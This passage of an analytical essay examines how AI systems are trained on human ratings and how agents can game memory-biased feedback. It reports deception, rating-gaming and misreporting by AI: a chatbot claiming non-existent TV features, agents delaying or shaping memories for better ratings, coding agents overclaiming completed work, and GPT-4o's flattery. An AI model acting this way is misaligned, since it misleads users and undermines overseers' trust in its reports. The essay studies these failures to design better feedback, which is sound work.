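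This is too quick, because a person who cares only about experience could also change plans. The table gives invented totals for two holidays.

| | Enjoyment during the trip | Enjoyment of the memories | Total if remembered | Total if erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic trek | 100 | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| Beach | 130 | 10 | 140 | 130 |

Someone who adds up all the enjoyment a holiday brings, including the enjoyment of remembering it, will normally choose the trek, but will choose the beach if the memories will be erased. Changing plans therefore shows that memories are worth something, as the argument from consequences holds, but it doesn't show that how people later rate a holiday from memory is the right measure of it.

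If, as Kahneman estimates, forgetting the trip would deprive him of only an hour and a half of recollection, the lost pleasure is too small to explain a change of plan unless the two holidays were almost equally good. He would need another reason for going to Antarctica, such as wanting to be someone who has been there. That would support the argument from planning. But the drug would also remove whatever he had learned and his memory of any friends he made, so the example doesn't isolate the value of a good story. A person would be treating memory as all that counts only if they thought an enjoyable but forgotten fortnight was worth nothing.

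The other thought experiment is to imagine having an operation without an anaesthetic, followed by complete amnesia. A post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2012) reports that many people find this acceptable. Kahneman was one of them. The post disagrees and accuses them of callousness towards their experiencing selves.

Since the patient will never remember the pain, it can't worsen a later judgment or the patient's own account of their life. Any objection to the operation must therefore be about how it feels at the time, which supports the view that experience matters in itself. People who don't mind the operation seem to give that experience little weight, but even they might accept an anaesthetic if it were free and carried no risk. If so, the forgotten pain does matter to them.

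The amnesic man whose toaster shocks him every morning is in much the same position as a patient who forgets a painful operation. Anyone who thinks he should use the safe toaster, but wouldn't mind the operation, has to explain the difference. One possible difference is that the operation has a purpose. But then the purpose makes the pain acceptable, and the amnesia matters less than it first appears to.

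### Weight as value and weight as error

When people give extra weight to an ending, they are making an error if they would correct that weight after seeing the full record of the experience. Otherwise, the weight expresses a value. Alexandrova's mountaineer, who decides on reflection that a long, gruelling climb was as good as life gets, would probably keep her view after seeing the low scores, because she already knows the climb was gruelling. The preference for the longer cold-water trial looks like an error, because people almost always reject that trial when they compare descriptions of the two.

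The distinction can be written as a sum. Take the average of a user's momentary ratings, her closing rating, and the *informed verdict* she would give with the full record before her, all on the same scale. Then

closing rating − average = (informed verdict − average) + (closing rating − informed verdict)

The first bracket is the part of the gap that reflects her values, and the second is error. Suppose her momentary ratings average 5 and her closing rating is 8. After going through the record, she lowers the closing rating to 7 because she had forgotten how often she had to repeat herself. She keeps it above 5 because the last reply solved her problem. Of the three-point gap, two points reflect her values and one is error.

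People can give the same rating for different reasons. When reminded of the 20 glorious minutes, the man with the ruined symphony might say he had been too harsh. Or he might say that the whole piece builds towards its final bars, so losing them spoiled the rest. The second answer illustrates Velleman's point, and data about the man's enjoyment could not refute it.

It takes some care to tell whether a person's weighting is an error or reflects what she values. The experiments with voters suggest that people may need to see a total, as well as the full record, before they correct an error. But showing a mountaineer a total could also lead her to give up a view she really holds, by suggesting that the total is what she ought to care about. The record also has to contain more than feelings, because the woman with the visa letter can't judge her half hour properly without knowing whether the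 system used her answers.

Alexandrova expects readers to disagree about her examples, with some wanting to revise their earlier judgement, some not, and some unable to decide. An informed verdict is the best available test of whether the weight people give an ending is a mistake, but the answer may vary each time someone asks.

### When the agent has shaped the memory

The four arguments are affected to different degrees when an agent shapes a memory to get a good rating. The argument from consequences is affected least, because a memory has effects whether or not it is accurate. A patient who returns for a check-up because a doctor deliberately made the end of a procedure milder benefits as much as one who returns for any other reason. But a user who fondly remembers the assistant that let her spreadsheet error grow, and then fixed it, will trust it with next year's budget. The argument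 can count for or against shaping a memory, depending on what the person does next, which the rating doesn't measure.

The argument from shape depends on whether the story is true. A teacher can honestly let students struggle with a problem before showing them the idea that solves it, if the struggle helps them understand the idea. The spreadsheet user also went through trouble followed by relief, but the assistant she thinks rescued her had needlessly delayed her and could have spared her the trouble. Likewise, the system that ignored the woman's answers could tell her, "All those questions paid off!", falsely suggesting that her half hour had a point.

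Planning for memories does not entitle an agent to falsify them. Someone who saves up for a trip to Antarctica wants to remember having been there. If a clinic offered to implant the memory at half the price, she would probably not consider it the same thing. *Preferring more pain to less* makes a related point with the example of a person whose family pretended to love them and mocked them in private. That person's life was worse than they believed, even if they never found out.

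The argument from authority holds up best, but it no longer supports using the closing rating. Sumner describes a woman who was content while her partner deceived her. Few people would tell her to stand by that judgement once she learned the truth, because her judgement has authority only when she knows the facts. Likewise, a five-star rating doesn't excuse an assistant that hid its delay from the user. The user's informed judgement is what counts, and gaming the rating by definition doesn't improve that judgement.

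An informed verdict protects people only while their standards remain their own. The novelist no longer noticed her weak sentences because her editing system had praised everything. Even if someone showed her every draft and every edit, she would still approve of those sentences.

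## Designing hindsight feedback that is harder to game

A user who gives a high rating to bad tax advice may be wrong for two separate reasons. She doesn't know that a penalty notice is coming, and she may have forgotten the three confusing replies she had to ask about again. Suppose her closing rating is 8 out of 10. If she had weighed everything that had happened so far, she would have given 6. Once the notice arrives, she would give 2. Her rating is then six points too high, and the error splits as

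8 − 2 = (8 − 6) + (6 − 2)

Two points come from her summing up the chat badly and four from her not knowing the outcome. These faults need different remedies, because rereading the chat won't tell her about a notice that hasn't arrived, and learning about the notice won't remind her of the confusing replies.

### Showing raters the outcome first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, deal with the unknown outcome. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards an AI system for making users too optimistic. RLHS, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, replaces the prediction with a simulated result:

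1. A user, usually a language model playing the part, asks the AI system for advice and makes a decision.
2. A *world model*, which is a model that predicts consequences, simulates what follows from the decision.
3. An evaluator sees the conversation and the outcome, and chooses between this episode and another one.
4. Developers train the AI system on these choices in the usual way.

The world model should not have access to what the chatbot told the user. That way, a chatbot's claim that a television has a certain feature won't give the simulated television that feature. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even if the world model is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on the chatbot's words. But a chatbot might still learn to steer users towards products that the world model simulates too favourably.

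Their main test is a shopping task. The chatbot sees a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, and the user has to ask about them. The user then buys one product or none. True utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks a feature the user required. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $800 and $1,000, buying the $1,000 one scores 0.8. If no television has the 8K resolution the user requires, the score is 0 when an honest chatbot leads the user to buy nothing and −1 when a chatbot talks the user into buying one.

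When Liang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on immediate ratings from simulated users, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the model said two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the ratings were instead given with simulated hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together.

They then tested two versions of a Llama 3 model on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it.

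| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to avoid the model that served people worse. However, the researchers gave participants their shopping requirements and had them choose from a few set questions with prepared answers. The study is good evidence about unknown outcomes, but it can't show how people sum up a long conversation.

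RLHS doesn't stop evaluators from adding up the moments of an episode badly, because they still give one verdict on the whole episode. It may make the problem worse, since the outcome becomes the new ending. Judging by the outcome is reasonable for shopping, where the purchase is what matters. But for the assistant that let a spreadsheet error grow before fixing it, the simulated outcome would be a correct budget, and an evaluator might be just as pleased as if the assistant had pointed out the error at once.

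### Asking at random times

With momentary ratings, the developer computes the total. A system could ask the user for a rating after one randomly chosen turn and multiply it by the number of turns. For conversation B, whose six turns felt like 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 and 9, this gives 18 two-thirds of the time and 54 one-third of the time. Both estimates are far from the true total of 30, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 30, so the errors average out over many conversations.

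Volunteers in experience-sampling studies will answer random prompts for a week, but ordinary chatbot users may be less patient. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) reports that users seldom voted on a chatbot's replies, and describes such feedback as cumbersome and sparse. The researchers preferred signals that users give without being asked, such as laughter and positive wording, but found that maximising these was not a perfect substitute for human judgements of quality.

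People also use rating scales differently, so Wang and colleagues adjusted an automatic judge's scores to match each user's past ratings. One version shifts the scores so that their average equals the user's earlier average. This makes users comparable, but it would also hide a real improvement in the service.

Random prompts give an agent no reason to save effort for the end, but it can still game how developers combine the answers. If they use the sum, the agent gains by dragging out a conversation, as the companion apps did. If they use the average, it gains by stopping at a high point. If annoyed users ignore the prompts, the average will also overstate how good the service was. Over longer periods, the agent gains by making users easier to please, which is the problem with the real-time reward objective.

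### Surprise and delay

A simpler approach is to ask for one overall verdict at a moment the agent can't predict. Suppose a rater judges only by the latest turn. If the agent knows the question will come after turn ten, it puts all 100 units of effort there. If the question is equally likely to come after any of the ten turns, each turn has a weight of 0.1 and the best plan is to put 10 units into each, so the agent has no incentive to favor the last turn.

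Asking for the rating at a random turn works much less well if the rater follows the peak-end rule. Each turn then gets a weight of 0.05 from its chance of being the last one before the question. But if the first turn is the best, it is also the peak whenever the question comes, which adds 0.5. The first turn therefore has a weight of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. These are the earlier model's weights with the first and last turns swapped, so the agent puts 93 units into its first reply and neglects the rest. Total quality is again 17.5. Forgetting would weaken this incentive, since a rater may no longer remember an excellent first reply by turn nine. A rating requested halfway through also can't reflect whether the agent finished the job.

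Waiting before asking for a rating might reduce how much the ending affects it. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, describe a holiday study in which peak and end feelings predicted people's judgments of the holiday after a day and after three weeks, but not after seven weeks. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* places the change between three and seven weeks, after which people rely more on general knowledge about an event than on its details.

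Strijbosch and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 40 students watched a virtual-reality film that begins happily and ends with a killing. The students' overall ratings averaged about 5.9 right after the film and 5.1 a week later, while their ratings of the separate scenes averaged 4.9. The average overall rating moved closer to the average scene rating, but this doesn't show that individual students had begun to weigh the scenes more evenly.

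Other results suggest that designers can't rely on delay. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that the length of the delay made no difference in Fredrickson and Kahneman's film study. The hospital patients' memories still followed their pain at its peak and at the end months later.

A delayed survey gives real outcomes time to appear, so the tax penalty can affect the rating. But fewer people will respond, and training has to wait for their answers. An agent could also send users a cheerful reminder of its successes the day before the survey. If people answer from their general opinion of the assistant, one badly handled conversation may hardly affect the rating.

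### Forewarning and running totals

Telling people at the start that they will have to judge the whole conversation takes almost no effort. In the allocator games, participants who were warned this way gave less extra weight to the latest payments. But they had numbers to tally, and users have no such numbers for the value of each reply. A user who is thinking about the coming rating may also start testing the assistant instead of using it, so forewarning probably suits paid raters better. An agent could still game the rating by offering its own tally, such as "That's three problems solved!"

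The voter experiments suggest showing people a total before they rate. The format of the record matters too. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) revisited Varey and Kahneman's early experiment with strangers' discomfort ratings, giving 113 students the same kind of episodes, lasting 15 to 50 minutes. Students who saw lists of numbers largely ignored duration, while those who saw bar charts, each with room for the full 50 minutes, rated longer episodes as clearly worse.

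In a second experiment, charts that ended when the episode ended were only partly effective. Liersch and McKenzie concluded that people estimate how much of a chart the bars fill. Empty space to the right of a short episode makes it look less bad, and ending the chart with the episode removes that cue.

The share of students whose ratings best fitted a sum rose from 5 per cent with lists to 37 per cent with charts, but the share whose ratings best fitted the peak-end rule also rose, from 19 to 34 per cent. A chart can therefore make people take duration into account while some of them still overweight the peak and the end. The students were also judging discomfort they hadn't felt, so they had nothing to remember.

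For a chatbot, the record could be a chart of the user's momentary ratings on a fixed time axis, with the total printed beside it. The closing rating is still needed because it lets users account for what the momentary ratings don't measure. For example, a user might decide that the resulting letter was worth half an hour of tedious questions.

When episodes are short, raters can simply rewatch them, though few people would watch a half-hour conversation twice. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), participants compared short videos of an agent's behaviour that played side by side in an endless loop with no time limit. The researchers hoped this would partly reduce the peak-end effect.

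### Learning how raters weigh the turns

Developers could also leave the rating as it is and correct it afterwards. Most reward models assume that a rater scores each step independently and adds up the scores. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let earlier events affect how the rater judges later ones:

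G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

G is the rating of the whole episode, and R is the contribution of action a in situation s. The new *hidden state* h carries forward whatever matters from earlier steps, such as a fact about the world or the rater's mood. δ is the rule for updating h. The model learns R and δ together by making its predicted totals as close as possible to the actual ratings.

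In one test by Early and colleagues, a simulated agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key. Its current position doesn't show whether it has the key, but the hidden state can. Agents trained with these models did as well as, and sometimes better than, agents with direct access to the true rewards and hidden states. Early and colleagues name the peak-end rule as one of the human biases that could make rewards depend on earlier events. But programmed rules supplied all the ratings in these tests, so the results don't show that the method can recover how people remember.

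Predicting a distorted rating more accurately doesn't remove the distortion. It could even help an agent exploit it, especially as Early and colleagues pass the hidden state to the agent during training. If that state tracked a user's mood, the agent would have a running estimate of it. The developer has to take the distortion out before training begins. In the simplest case, each turn's position has its own weight:

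closing rating = Σ wₜ · q(replyₜ)

where q is the quality of a reply. If similar replies turn up at different positions, the developer can estimate both w and q, then train the agent on the plain sum of q. In the ten-turn model, that restores 10 units of effort per turn. The regression by Smith and colleagues is a step in this direction, since it estimated a separate weight for each of a chatbot's six replies.

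The correction depends on accurate weights. Liersch and McKenzie found that an average and the peak-end rule fitted their group's mean ratings of number lists almost equally well, although three times as many students averaged as followed the rule. A developer who estimates one set of weights for everyone could similarly misjudge how individual users form their ratings. Weights can also change with the delay before the rating, or once the agent starts behaving differently. And if the tenth turn finally fixed the user's bug, a correction that treats it like any other turn would undervalue it.

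### Who writes the record

Showing people a record helps only if the record is accurate, and often the agent writes it. When a developer hands a task to a coding agent, the same agent usually writes the summary the developer comes back to. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't alarming in itself because a summary has to leave most things out. But the further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the summary tended to resemble the plan.

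Agents also claim to have done work that they haven't. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the final report misled readers by claiming full coverage or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

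*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found false or unsupported claims in 37 per cent of 435 reports from everyday programming. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69 per cent overstated success. One agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. If the user had rated the session after reading the report but before restarting the server, the rating would have reflected the agent's claim rather than whether the repair worked, and training on it would have rewarded the agent for making the claim.

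The software that runs an agent can keep a log that the agent doesn't write, and another model can check the agent's report against it. Yang and colleagues built such a checker. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points better than the same model given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. An agent trained against the checker might learn to write vaguer reports, with fewer claims to check. A log of actions also doesn't show what an agent noticed but didn't report, which is what the user with the spreadsheet would most need to know.

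### Thumbs up for flattery

Momentary ratings can go wrong even when memory isn't distorted. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It gave no figure for the effect of the thumbs ratings alone.

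Tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

Users choose when to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so these ratings are not a random sample of how people feel. Asking for ratings at random moments would fix that, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, because flattery can feel good in the moment. Flattery that people enjoy doesn't strictly count as gaming the rating, since it improves their experience, but it is still bad service if it encourages someone to leave a job on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the model's flattery, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

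### Harms too slow for any of these ratings

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem goes beyond flattery. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences while paying too little attention to how repeated use affects people. They list possible harms to thinking, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

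A specialist could have been right to rate every session in that year highly, because each one saved time and did no noticeable harm by itself. Ratings given during or at the end of a session would not have shown the loss of skill. Simulated hindsight would reveal it only if the world model could predict how a year of use changes a person's skills. Denton and colleagues add that people need expertise to supervise AI systems well, so the loss also makes them worse raters.

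The evidence for such harms is still hard to interpret. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that AI is one influence among many, and that some long-term effects are good. For example, rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can give someone more confidence in the real one. Their case against relying on short-term ratings doesn't depend on every listed harm being common, because those ratings would miss even a rare one.

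A longer time frame isn't enough if developers measure the wrong thing. Developers of recommender systems moved from counting clicks to measuring whether people kept using the service, but people also keep using things they are addicted to. A better test for the novelist whose editing system praises everything would be whether she can still find the weak sentences in an unfamiliar draft without help. Such tests are expensive, and it's unclear who should decide which skills matter, since a user may be happy to lose a skill that a developer thinks she should keep.

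### Rewarding agreement

Since momentary and retrospective ratings have different weaknesses, a developer could reward an agent only where they agree. In the earlier ten-turn model, the agent has 100 units of effort, and the rater's closing rating, C, is half the average turn plus half the peak-end score. M is the average of the momentary ratings. Under the plan that maximises C, M is 1.75 and C is 5.70.

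Averaging the two ratings doesn't help enough. The average turn has half the weight in C, so it has three-quarters of the weight in the mean of M and C, and the agent still puts 68 units into the last turn. A stricter rule is to use the *lower* of the two ratings as the agent's reward. The lower rating can never exceed M, and M is highest, at 3.16, when every turn gets 10 units. C is also 3.16 in that case, so an even split gives the agent the highest possible reward.

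A developer could also pay C in full as long as it is no more than one point above M, and nothing otherwise. If the first nine turns have quality x and the last has quality y, then

C − M = 0.45 · (y − x)

so the last turn may be up to 2.22 points better than the others. The agent uses all of this allowance. It puts about 8.2 units into each of the first nine turns and 26 into the last, for qualities of 2.87 and 5.09.

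| What the agent earns | Effort on the last turn | Reward | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing rating | 93 | 5.70 | 17.5 |
| Mean of both ratings | 68 | 3.95 | 25.3 |
| Closing rating, if at most one point above the momentary average | 26 | 4.09 | 30.9 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 10 | 3.16 | 31.6 |

In this model, the lower-of-two rule does no better than momentary ratings alone. The retrospective rating helps when the momentary one is misleading. If a user rates flattering advice 8 at the time but 3 after seeing the outcome, the rule scores it 3, below plain advice that the user rates 6 both times.

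The rule penalises experiences that are unpleasant but worthwhile. In the earlier example of two 40-minute lessons, the student who received worked solutions had an average experience of 7, and the one who had to struggle had an average of 4.25. Suppose that after a test the next day they rate their lessons 4 and 8. Taking the lower number for each student gives 4 and 4.25, so the harder lesson scores only slightly higher. If its average had been below 4, training would have favoured the lesson that taught less.

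Carroll and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with a rule they call ParetoUD. It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before or after the change, would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing:

expected total of R_θ with the system ≥ expected total of R_θ without it, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. For Bob, whom the system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Requiring more judgements to agree leaves fewer useful things that an agent may do.

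A developer could instead look more closely when the two ratings are far apart. The user would see the log, the outcome and the total, and then rate the conversation again. The woman with the visa letter could check the log to see whether the system had used her answers or a template, and then keep or lower her high rating. This would take too much work to do for every conversation, but most might not need it. The developer would also have to review a random sample of conversations in which the ratings agree, because an agent that flatters a user throughout can raise both.
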